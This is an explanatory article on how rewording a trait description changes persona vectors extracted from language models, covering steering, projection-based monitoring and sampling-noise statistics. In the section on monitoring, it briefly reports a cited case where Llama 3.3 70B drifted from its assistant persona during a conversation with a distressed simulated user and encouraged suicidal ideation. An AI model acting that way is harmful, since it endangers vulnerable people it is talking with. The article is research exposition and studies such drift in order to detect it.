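# How the wording of a trait description changes the direction extracted from a language model

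## From a written description to a direction in the model

A trait direction is a list of numbers, computed from a language model's internal activity, that represents a behavioural trait such as sycophancy, humour or malice. Much of the literature calls it a persona vector. Researchers add it to the model's activity while the model writes to strengthen or weaken the trait, or they score the trait by measuring how far the activity already points in that direction. Since 2025, researchers have commonly started with a written trait description, which consists of the trait's name and a sentence or paragraph defining it. An automatic procedure then turns the description into a direction.

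The same trait can have several descriptions, even within one paper. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines "sycophantic" in one place as "telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true" and in another as "agreeing with the user regardless of correctness". The first definition includes flattery and comfort, while the second covers only matters on which a user can be right or wrong. No study known as of December 2026 changes only the wording of a description, so whether these two would produce the same direction has to be inferred from how the procedure works and from experiments that come close to that test.

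### The residual stream and directions in it

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, a transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models) keeps a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, that starts out encoding the token and its position. The network's layers then work on that vector in turn. Each layer takes the current numbers, computes something from them and adds the result back in. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule is

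hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is whatever that layer computes. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the contribution of every layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each token has its own stream, but a layer's attention components also draw on the streams of all earlier tokens, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. An instruction at the top of a conversation can therefore affect the vector of every word the model writes afterwards.

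At any one layer, the residual stream for a token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The method assumes that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to one direction, so activations from sycophantic answers should on average lie further along the sycophancy direction than activations from candid ones.

Steering uses the arrow as a push. At a chosen layer, the researcher changes the stream h while the model writes:

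h ← h + αv

Here v is the trait direction and α sets the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the trait and a negative α suppresses it. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered along ten personality directions and had a second model rate the answers for each trait from 0 to 100. For "careless", the rating rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at α = 1 and 96.2 at α = 2. For "self-interested", it rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at α = 2, a small increase they attribute to safety training. Ratings also varied with the layer. In the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average was 71.4 when they steered at layer 20 and between 50.5 and 56.9 at the four other layers they tried.

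Pushing a model too far along a direction makes its text incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, hardly changed as coherence fell, so the damage is easy to miss.

Monitoring uses the same arrow as a ruler. The readout for an activation a is its projection onto the direction:

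s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The projection of an activation onto a trait direction v is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the length of v, and a high value means that the activation lies far along the trait direction. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool that uses this projection to help people design their own chatbots. The tool takes the user's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), records the model's activation at the last token, and projects it onto directions for eight traits before the chatbot has written anything. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracks the projection through whole conversations, using a direction that runs between role-played characters and the model's default assistant persona. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the projection for Llama 3.3 70B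 moved away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal ideation.

### The extraction procedure

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and later papers reuse it with small changes. The trait description first goes to a language model, the prompt writer. As Feng and colleagues describe it, this model uses the description to write five instruction pairs, forty questions and a rubric.

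An instruction pair consists of two system prompts, one telling the model to show the trait and one telling it to show the opposite. In one of Karny and colleagues' pairs for empathy, the first prompt calls for deep understanding and compassion, and the second calls for detachment and a focus on facts alone. The questions give the model an occasion to show the trait. One of theirs is how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Half of the forty questions are used for extraction and the other half for testing. A judge model uses the rubric, a set of scoring instructions, to rate how strongly a response shows the trait.

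The model under study then answers each extraction question under each instruction. Five instruction pairs and twenty questions give 200 combinations, half of them on the trait side. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original pipeline sampled ten responses per combination.

Models do not always follow the instruction, so a judge scores each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers drop the ones that fail the cutoff. Karny and colleagues kept trait-side responses that scored above 50 and opposite-side responses that scored below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, also required a coherence score of at least 50, which keeps garbled text out of the averages. The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five responses pass the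 filter on either side, which happened for only one of 240 traits, "evil".

The last step is a subtraction:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To compute h⁺, researchers run one surviving trait-side response through the model together with its prompt and average the residual stream at a chosen layer over the response's tokens. The term mean(h⁺) is the mean of these vectors over all surviving trait-side responses, and h⁻ and mean(h⁻) are defined the same way for the opposite side. The resulting vector, v, has as many entries as the residual stream, and each layer has its own v. Researchers choose a layer either by testing which one steers best, as Feng and colleagues did, or by fixing one near the middle of the network, as Wu and Henriksson did.

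This difference of means cancels whatever the two sides have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every other difference between them, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If the trait-side answers are also longer or more cheerful, v can include length or cheerfulness too.

### Where the wording enters

In the standard procedure, the model under study receives only text that the prompt writer composed from the description, not the description itself. The wording can still affect the result through the instructions, the questions and the rubric, which both filters the responses before the averaging and scores the steered model afterwards.

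The wording of a trait description affects the direction most directly through the instructions. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes a template for requesting five distinct pairs of instructions from the prompt writer, with slots for the name and description of both the trait and a benign counterpart. Rewording the trait's description may lead the prompt writer to emphasise a different behaviour. The instructions affect the activations both by changing what the model writes and by remaining in the context while the model computes the residual stream for each response token. Two instructions that led to exactly the same answer could therefore still give slightly different vectors.

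The description of the opposite deserves as much attention as the description of the trait, because the direction is the difference between their averages. Wu and Henriksson contrast "sycophantic" with "candid", while Karny and colleagues contrast it with "honest". A candid answer volunteers criticism, but an honest one may only avoid saying anything false, so the two choices could give different directions even when the trait average is the same.

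The description's wording affects the direction through the questions when the prompt writer composes them for the trait, as in the template above. Some researchers avoid this by using a fixed pool of questions. *Anatomy of Post-Training*, for example, uses the same 240 questions, taken from Lu and colleagues, for all of its traits. But a fixed pool can bring other traits into the answers, as Kocielnik and colleagues document. They extracted a direction for risk-taking with twelve questions originally written to probe the Big Five, the five broad personality dimensions of standard psychology. Three of the twelve concern planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. A risk-seeking character asked about a deadline would almost inevitably sound disorganised, and the trait-side answers were spontaneous and unplanned as well as bold.

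The wording can also affect the rubric used to filter responses before they are averaged. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the same judge template for every trait and change only the definition, so in their set-up the definition directly affects which responses enter the averages. Kocielnik and colleagues did not use a filter. Their examples show that the mean included responses a filter might have removed, such as refusals of the persona on the grounds that an AI has no personal experiences. After extraction, the rubric usually scores the steered answers too, so a new wording can change both the vector and how it is evaluated. Where researchers use those scores to choose the layer, the wording can also change that choice.

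Some variants of the procedure use the trait description more directly. Kocielnik and colleagues skip the prompt writer and paste the description word for word into five fixed system prompt templates, so any rewording appears in the system prompt itself. One template opens by telling the model it has a strongly "risk-seeking and bold" personality.

The trait's name alone can determine whether a direction can be extracted. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" direction from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the word "evil" in the system prompt, the model refused to produce trait-side responses, so the formula had none to average. The template in *LLM Persona Unlearning* forbids the prompt writer to use the trait's exact name in the instructions, which would prevent the name from affecting extraction in this way.

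Sometimes a language model writes the trait description. For *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Claude Sonnet 4 received only a trait name and wrote the one-sentence description, the instruction pairs and the rubric.

These papers establish that there are ways for a description's wording to affect the extracted direction. They provide little evidence of how large the effect is, because they do not compare different wordings of a description while keeping the rest of the pipeline the same.

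### One trait, two wordings

In this invented example, two researchers want a direction for sycophancy. Researcher A describes the trait as "agrees with the user's claims even when they are wrong", while Researcher B describes it as "flatters the user and tells them what they want to hear". Their pipelines are otherwise identical. The table shows what might follow.

| Step | Wording A | Wording B |
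|---|---|---|
| Trait instruction | Accept whatever the user asserts and drop any objection. | Make users feel good about themselves and their work. |
| Opposite instruction | Correct the user whenever the facts are against them. | Assess the user's work plainly, without compliments. |
| Typical question | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, isn't it?" | "Here is my first poem. What do you think?" |
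| Response that passes the filter | Confirms the claim about the Great Wall. | Calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece. |
| Response that fails the filter | Praises the question, then corrects the claim. | Accepts a false claim in a flat, neutral tone. |

False agreement and flattery are two facets of sycophancy, that is, two distinct behaviours that the one word covers. Say that the surviving trait-side responses divide cleanly between them. Let m₁ be the average activation for false agreement, m₂ the average for flattery, and p the share of responses that flatter. Then

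mean(h⁺) = (1 − p)m₁ + p·m₂

If wording A gives p = 0.2 and wording B gives p = 0.7, the trait-side average shifts by 0.5(m₂ − m₁), half of the gap between the facets. The effect on the vector depends on how far apart the model's activations for flattery and false agreement are. If they nearly coincide, the researchers get nearly the same vector from quite different responses, but if they are far apart, the vector's direction changes. The opposite side's average shifts too, because correcting a fact and withholding a compliment are different behaviours, and this second shift may add to the first or partly cancel it.

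This arithmetic simplifies what happens in a real model by treating m₁ and m₂ as the same under both wordings, although the instructions themselves also affect the activations. The text of the responses can also be a poor guide to the vector's effect. For Kocielnik and colleagues' risk-taking direction, the trait-side responses read as low in conscientiousness, the Big Five dimension for being organised and dependable. Yet when the researchers steered with the resulting vector, the model rated itself higher on conscientiousness and every other Big Five scale.

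### Three questions to keep apart

To check whether rewording a description changes the vector's direction, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity between the original and new vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The direction will probably change somewhat even if the description stays the same, because the model samples its responses and a second run will usually produce different ones.

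Quite different vectors can push a model towards the same behaviour, so a change in the direction does not necessarily change how it steers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from successive stages in the training of the model OLMo-3-7B. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training, yet they still steered the finished model. A low cosine similarity therefore does not by itself show that steering has failed. The experiment varied the stage of training and kept the description the same, so it is only indirect evidence about wording.

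The reverse can happen as well. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, but the rule h + αv does not. Wu and Henriksson add the raw difference of means with the strength fixed at 2, so a description that produced a sharper contrast between the two sides would give a longer v and a harder push, even if the direction stayed exactly the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues remove this effect. They divide v by its length and scale the push to the typical size of the model's residual stream:

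h ← h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

where μ is that typical size and c is the strength, now a fraction of μ.

A steering result also depends on what the researchers measure. Kocielnik and colleagues used five methods to build directions from descriptions of a person's disposition and tested them on four models. The directions changed the models' questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons. In two tasks where the model chose how much risk to take, the directions had no more effect than random ones in any of 40 comparisons.

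Monitoring needs its own test because it involves no steering. The readout has to separate the activations behind sycophantic answers from others in ordinary use, where no instruction has told the model to be sycophantic. Researcher B's vector in the example above might steer a model towards sycophancy well and still give a high readout for every warm but accurate answer, because the average included warmth. Karny and colleagues tested their readouts without steering, on system prompts that another model had written to express each trait at five levels of intensity. The intended level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the readout for five of the eight traits, including empathy and toxicity, compared with 34% for hallucination.

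## Measuring whether two descriptions gave the same direction

Suppose researchers A and B compare the vectors from their two descriptions of sycophancy and find a cosine similarity of 0.75. They cannot tell from this number alone whether the wording mattered. To check, A can run the pipeline twice on the same description. If those two vectors also have a similarity of 0.75, sampling can account for the whole difference between A's and B's vectors. If their similarity is 0.99, the rewording did change the direction. A and B still would not know whether 0.75 is high or low, because vectors for two different traits, such as sycophancy and politeness, might be just as similar in the same model.

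Interpreting the cosine between directions extracted with two wordings requires two reference values, one from repeated extractions with the same description and one from descriptions of different traits.

### Repeating the extraction with the same description

Let δ be the difference of means that a researcher would get from an unlimited number of responses. With n responses on each side, the researcher gets v = δ + ε, where ε is sampling error. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each side. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of the activation vector's entries. Averaging n independent responses divides this sum by n, and subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the expected squared length of ε is 2 tr Σ / n.

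A second, independent run gives v′ = δ + ε′. The two errors have nothing to do with each other or with δ, so the expected dot product of v and v′ is just ‖δ‖². Each vector's expected squared length, however, includes its own error. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives

cos(v, v′) ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2 tr Σ / n)

The approximation works well when the error is spread over many dimensions, as it usually is in a residual stream with thousands of entries. The shortfall from 1 is the noise floor, which is how much two directions disagree even when they come from the same description.

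If tr Σ / ‖δ‖² = 5, a single response typically lies a little over twice as far from its own side's average as the two averages lie from each other. The expected cosine is then 1 / (1 + 10/100), or 0.91, with 100 responses per side, and 0.67 with 20.

A ratio of 5 is realistic. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama 2-7B-Chat, using pairs of prompts in which one ended with an answer showing the behaviour and the other with an answer not showing it. For the behaviours that responded best to steering, the difference within a single pair was about twice as long as the average difference, and for those that responded worst, it was more than four times as long. These figures put tr Σ / ‖δ‖² at roughly 1.5 and at least 7.5, respectively. The table gives the expected cosine between two independent runs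 for those values and for the worked example.

| tr Σ / ‖δ‖² | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.990 |
| 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.985 |

### Responses that share an instruction or a question

The n in the formula counts independent responses. The original pipeline samples about 1,000 responses per side, but they are not independent, so the reassuring result in the last column does not apply to them. Each side uses only five instructions, so about 200 responses share each instruction and its peculiarities. If one instruction happens to stress compliments, all 200 of its responses lean towards compliments. Using more instructions would average this out, but sampling more responses under the same instruction does not.

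Survey statisticians handle the same problem with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)κ)

Here m is the number of responses per instruction, and κ is the share of the total spread that comes from differences between instructions. Assuming κ is 0.1, 1,000 responses from five instructions are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. With a spread ratio of 5, this lowers the expected cosine from 0.99 to 0.83. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 responses per side for each of their 240 traits, also from five instruction pairs per trait. With the same κ, those 2,400 are equivalent to about 49 independent responses. Generating more responses from five instructions can't raise this number above 5/κ, or 50.

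Questions cause a milder version of the problem. The subtraction removes a question's topic but not its effect on how the two sides differ. For instance, a sycophantic model has more room for flattery when asked to comment on a poem than when asked for a train time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues crossed 20 questions with five instructions to get 100 responses per side. Those responses contain less information than 100 responses that each had a different question and instruction.

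*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) compares directions extracted from recorded speech rather than from trait descriptions. Kuli extracted emotion directions from Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, using 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers. Kuli then built the "angry" direction twice, each time from a different five speakers, and the two vectors had a cosine of only 0.65, even though each used hundreds of recordings. Using the same speakers for different emotions made their directions look more similar than they were. Kuli estimates that about a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

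To get a fair reference value, researcher A has to repeat the extraction by sending the unchanged description back to the prompt writer and starting from new instructions, questions and rubric. If A keeps the old instructions and only samples new responses, the peculiarities of those instructions enter both vectors and raise the cosine. Because a reworded description gets new instructions, A may then mistake the prompt writer's ordinary variation for an effect of wording.

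### Correcting a cosine for noise

Once each description has its own repeat-extraction cosine, researchers can estimate what the cosine between the two descriptions would be without sampling error. Call the repeat-extraction cosines R₁ and R₂. Error makes each measured vector longer but adds nothing, on average, to the dot product between them, so the observed cosine comes out too small by a factor of √(R₁R₂). Dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage:

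cos(δ₁, δ₂) ≈ cos(v₁, v₂) / √(R₁R₂)

If one description repeats at 0.91 and the other at 0.67, an observed cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.77 after correction.

Psychologists have long applied this correction to correlations between imperfect tests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses it to study how irrelevant text in a prompt changes language models' answers. The pattern of affected questions was almost uncorrelated between models. Each model's own pattern had a reliability of at least 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Noise could not explain the lack of correlation, because dividing a number close to zero by 0.75 leaves it close to zero.

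A researcher who can run only one extraction can split its data in half and compare the two resulting vectors. Because each half has fewer responses, the cosine between them, r, underestimates the value for the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2r / (1 + r), corrects for this. In the worked example, two halves of 50 responses would have a cosine of 0.83, so the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.91 for 100 responses. The two halves should use different instructions, for the same reason that Kuli separated the speakers.

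The correction makes a large difference in Kuli's data. Angry and surprise directions built from different speakers had an observed cosine of 0.60. Angry directions from different speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and the margins Kuli reports imply a value between 0.61 and 0.65 for surprise. The corrected cosine between angry and surprise is then between 0.92 and 0.95, so the observed 0.60 is nearly as high as these recordings allow. Moshi's activations still distinguish the two emotions, since a simple classifier trained on them identified speech as angry, happy or surprised correctly about two-thirds of the time, against one-third by chance. A corrected cosine near 1 is therefore evidence that two extractions found nearly the same direction, but not that the model treats the two concepts as one.

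The correction is unreliable when R₁ and R₂ are low, because both are estimates and small errors in them then change the result a great deal and can push it above 1. The formula also requires the errors in the two vectors to be independent. If A and B use the same twenty questions, they share part of their error, which raises the observed cosine and makes the two descriptions look more alike than they are.

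Subtracting one direction from the other also gives a test for a real difference that does not rely on the size of the cosine. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) takes one direction linked to false negatives and another linked to false positives, and compares their cosine with split-half values instead of with 1. It then subtracts one direction from the other and projects new patients onto the result. If the two directions were the same, the result would be only estimation noise, which should rank new patients no better than chance. Researchers A and B could do the same with their two sycophancy vectors and a fresh set of responses elicited by both descriptions. If the difference between the vectors separated A's new responses from B's, the wording would have changed the direction in a way that sampling does not explain.

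### Measured noise floors

No known study repeats the whole pipeline, including the prompt writer, on an unchanged description. The available measurements each cover part of it.

Braun measured how quickly a vector stabilises as the number of examples grows. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations at layer 13. Braun then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

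These cosines are higher than two separate extractions would give, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, and the reference contained less noise than a second small sample would. Under the formula above, a cosine of 0.9 between a subset of 100 pairs and the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between two independent samples of 100. For 150 pairs, 0.95 corresponds to about 0.86. Most of Braun's behaviours had higher cosines than these. But if a behaviour's direction takes many samples to stabilise, and two wordings with 100 responses each give a cosine of 0.8, noise could explain nearly all of the difference between them.

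The vectors stabilised with fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer. They also needed far fewer pairs when Braun added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and recorded the activation before any answer. Subsets of ten pairs then reached 0.95 for most behaviours. Braun attributes this to closer agreement among the activation differences from individual pairs. Some of that agreement could come from wording repeated across pairs. If so, a different instruction might give an equally stable vector that points in a different direction.

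Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how the choice of judge, the model that filters the responses, affects the extracted vector. They repeated their extraction from OLMo-3-7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, keeping the prompts, cutoffs and layer the same. For all four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine of at least 0.93. For "evil", they also tried three forms of prompt, and the two vectors were less similar when fewer responses passed the filter. The cosine was 0.994 for the form with a pass rate of 72%, 0.983 at 28% and 0.928 at 14%. When fewer responses pass, each response on which the judges disagree has more influence on the average.

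Replacing the judge changed which responses were averaged but barely changed the vectors. Rewording the definition in the rubric also affects which responses are averaged, though it might change the scores more than replacing the judge did. Because the instructions stayed the same when the judge was replaced, the result is not a baseline for wording changes that alter the instructions.

Software can also make extracted directions differ. The open-source library repeng extracts steering vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of data varies most. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad reports that the library used a randomised version of PCA for models with wide residual streams and did not fix the random seed, so the same activations gave a different vector on every run. For strong concepts the change was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract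 ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Switching to exact PCA removes the problem.

bamdad also found that repeng's PCA method fails when every pair uses the same trait-side prompt. PCA subtracts the average difference before it looks for variation, and in that set-up the average difference is the concept itself. The vector that comes out represents variation among the opposite-side prompts. Two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4 under this method, compared with 0.98 for the difference of means.

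The choice of method matters less when both methods keep the contrast between the two sides. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses and compassionate from dismissive ones. At every layer, the classifier's direction was close to the difference of means computed from the same data. Anyone comparing descriptions can rule out a fault like repeng's by running the extraction code twice on one saved set of activations. The two resulting directions should have a cosine of 1.

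### How similar different traits are

Random directions are the wrong baseline for judging the cosine between two wordings, because directions for different traits are not random with respect to each other. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.017 for a residual stream with 3,584 entries. Almost any cosine between two wordings looks large compared with that.

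Trait directions can be related even when their mean cosine is near zero, because positive and negative values cancel. This happens in the data from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), which reports 385 trait directions with a mean cosine of 0.003 across all 73,920 pairs. A single axis accounts for 36.6% of the variance among the directions. If the directions have similar lengths, a typical pair must then have a cosine of at least about 0.36 in absolute value, some twenty times the value for random directions in a space of the same size.

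Among Feng and colleagues' ten personality directions, "calm" and "dependable" have a cosine of 0.75, "outgoing" and "careless" 0.64, and "nervous" and "careless" 0.60. "Calm" and "careless" have a cosine of −0.71, although the researchers did not define them as opposites. The researchers describe "calm" as emotional stability under pressure and "dependable" as organisation, discipline and attention to detail. These traits belong to different dimensions of the Big Five, so a cosine of 0.75 between two wordings of "sycophantic" would not show that both describe the same trait.

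Feng and colleagues think that such cosines reflect associations in the training text, where calm people are often also reliable. The extraction procedure may also contribute. Without steering, their model scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable. Its normal behavior may therefore be close to the trait side of both contrasts, so both vectors could partly point from out-of-character behavior to normal behavior. Two descriptions of sycophancy could share a similar component, pointing from normal to out-of-character behavior, which would raise their cosine without having much to do with sycophancy.

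Trait vectors with a high cosine similarity can still have different effects when used for steering. When Feng and colleagues steered with the "nervous" vector at a strength of 2, the nervousness rating rose by 84 points and the carelessness rating rose by 15.

Directions for roles show the same pattern. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the vectors for "Peacekeeper" and "Pacifist", which are close in meaning, have a cosine of 0.85 in a Gemma model and 0.79 in a Qwen model. "Skeptic" and "Devil's Advocate", also close in meaning, reach 0.64 and 0.71. But in Gemma, "Judge" and "Peacekeeper" have a cosine of 0.65, about the same as "Skeptic" and "Devil's Advocate", even though the researchers had grouped "Judge" with the critical roles. Not all directions in these models are similar, since every role vector had a cosine below 0.17 with a separately extracted sycophancy vector.

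For sycophancy, a useful comparison set would include neighbouring traits such as politeness, warmth and agreeableness, all extracted from the same model with the same pipeline and noise correction. If two wordings of "sycophantic" have a corrected cosine of 0.9 with each other and neither exceeds 0.5 with any neighbouring trait, there is good reason to treat them as versions of one direction. If warmth also has a cosine of 0.9 with them, the cosine is not enough to determine whether the two wordings gave the same direction.

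### A shared part and a wording-specific part

Ten wordings of one trait give 45 pairwise cosines. A simple model summarises them by treating each wording's vector, scaled to length 1, as a mixture of something common to all the wordings and something particular to that one:

vᵢ = √ρ · s + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ

Here, s is the shared direction and uᵢ is the part specific to wording i. Both have length 1, and the specific parts are perpendicular to s and to each other. Multiplying out the dot product of any two wordings' vectors leaves only the shared term, so their cosine is ρ.

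If the vectors from two wordings have a cosine of ρ with each other, each has a larger cosine, √ρ, with the shared direction s. A ρ of 0.5 gives 0.71, and a ρ of 0.25 gives 0.5. Two vectors can therefore have a fairly low cosine with each other while each has a substantial component along s. Averaging over several wordings strengthens that component relative to the rest.

In the model as written, uᵢ includes both sampling error and the effects of wording. Repeating the extraction with the same wording separates the two. The cosine between these repeats, R, is assumed here to be the same for every wording. If ρ is the observed cosine between different wordings, then a share ρ of a vector's squared length is common to all wordings, R − ρ is specific to its wording, and 1 − R is noise. With R = 0.91 and ρ = 0.60, the shares are 60%, 31% and 9%. Corrected for noise, the cosine between wordings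 is 0.60/0.91, or about 0.66.

The model fits only if the pairwise cosines are roughly equal. Suppose five of the ten descriptions stress flattery and five stress false agreement. The cosines might then be high within each group and low between the groups, and no single ρ would describe both. For Kuli's four emotions, the main shared axis accounted for 61 to 64% of the directions' combined squared length, about what the model predicts for ρ = 0.5. But the directions for angry, happy and surprise nearly coincided, while sad pointed in a clearly different direction. Researchers should therefore look at all the pairwise values before averaging them.

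Under the model, s may still not represent the trait, because the wordings can also share side effects of the procedure. For example, if the prompt writer always contrasts an enthusiastic assistant with a flat one, s will include enthusiasm. A high cosine similarity between s and a separately extracted enthusiasm direction would be a sign of this.

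## Paraphrases and different prompt writers

Paraphrasing is the mildest way to change a trait description, because it is meant to keep the trait the same. A direct test would be to extract a direction from each of several paraphrases of one description and compare the cosines between those directions with the noise floor. As of December 2026, there is no known experiment of this kind, although a paper on another subject may report one in its appendix.

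The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed text other than the trait description. Feng and colleagues and Braun changed the prompts used for extraction. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) rewords descriptions of programming tasks, and *SteerVLM* (2025) rewords the prompts given to a trained steering module. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) rewords prompts only after the vector has been computed. The table ranks these experiments by how closely the change resembles paraphrasing a trait description.

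| Source | What changed | What stayed the same | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The prompt writer, and so the instructions | The trait descriptions | Personality scores |
| *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* | The phrasing of a task description | The task | How often the intervention worked |
| *SteerVLM* | The wording of a pair of prompts | The trained module | Steering scores |
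| Braun | The format of the extraction prompts | The behaviour and the questions | Cosines and steering effects |
| *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* | The prompt at the time of use | The steering vector | Steering effects |

This section starts with Feng and colleagues because they used the trait pipeline itself, and because a new prompt writer replaces the instructions as a paraphrase would. Only Braun reports cosines between the resulting vectors.

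### Changing the prompt writer

Feng and colleagues had four language models write instruction pairs from the same ten trait definitions. They extracted vectors with each set of instructions, used the vectors to steer Llama-3-8B, and scored the steered model on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five dimension. Each dimension's score, out of 10, is the sum of the ratings for its two poles, such as outgoing and solitary. The table gives the average over the five dimensions.

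| Prompt writer | PersonalityBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Steering worked with all four writers, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on one proprietary model. They point out that even the lowest of the four scores beats two rival methods, which scored 8.20 and 8.39. But two other rivals in the same paper scored 9.43. One adjusts individual neurons linked to personality, and the other prompts the model with a trait description that a language model wrote. Steering scored higher than both with Claude as the writer, but lower than both with any of the Qwen models.

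The gap between 9.60 and 9.28 is probably real. Feng and colleagues report a variance of 0.74 for the Claude-written version, which implies a standard error of about 0.04 over 90 questions and five dimensions. But this standard error reflects only the spread of the answers. They do not report results for a second set of instructions by the same writer, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between one writer's attempts.

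They also report only behaviour scores for this test, not cosines between the vectors, so it is unclear whether the four writers' vectors differ in direction, length or both.

The instructions can affect behaviour when they are given directly to the model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of prompting Gemma-2-2B to express a given concept. One used a short context that a language model wrote for the concept, and the other inserted the concept into a fixed template. On a scale from 0 to 2, the custom-written context raised expression of the concept by 0.96 and the template by 0.77. The template also lowered the score for how well the answers addressed the user's request by 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the custom-written context. These prompts steered the model without vectors, but extraction relies on the same kind of text to bring out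 the trait.

Paraphrasing a trait description may have little effect on the extracted direction. A capable prompt writer already knows a good deal about sycophancy and may write much the same five instruction pairs whether the description says "tells people what they want to hear" or "says whatever will please the listener". Feng and colleagues' results fit this idea but do not test it, since all four writers received identical definitions.

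Some of those definitions also don't quite match their trait names, so the writer has to choose which to follow. The definition of "careless" starts with "Spontaneous, flexible, and less concerned with details", which is more favorable than the name. The writer might ask for sloppy work if it follows the name, or for improvisation if it follows the definition, and even a light paraphrase could change which it follows. Paraphrasing should matter less when the definition agrees with the trait name.

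### Seven kinds of extraction prompt

Braun also tested how the form of the extraction prompt affects the vector, using the same model and 36 behaviours as in the convergence test. Each behaviour or view, such as narcissism, wealth-seeking or an interest in music, has its own dataset of two-choice questions. Each prompt included one or more of three parts: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer already filled in. This gives seven types of prompt, because a prompt with none of these parts would be the same on both sides.

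For narcissism, the trait-side instruction asks for answers from someone with "a strong sense of self-importance", and the opposite instruction asks for someone who values humility. Braun recorded the activation at the answer token when the answer was filled in, and at the last token of the prompt otherwise. Braun built each vector from 250 training samples and tested all the vectors on 500 questions in a common format.

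Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Any two of the seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Neither has the answer filled in | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Both have the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both have the answer filled in, plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Braun reports a cosine above 0.99 between directions from repeated samples of one prompt type, for 200 to 500 samples. The convergence test in the same paper suggests a lower value for fully independent samples, perhaps 0.9 for some behaviours. Noise might therefore explain most of the gap between 0.86 and 1, but it cannot explain a cosine of 0.25.

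Part of the difference comes from where Braun recorded the activations. Braun notes that a model about to choose between A and B is doing something different from one that has just produced its choice and is predicting what follows. Comparisons across these two positions are therefore a poor guide to the effects of rewording, which leaves the position unchanged.

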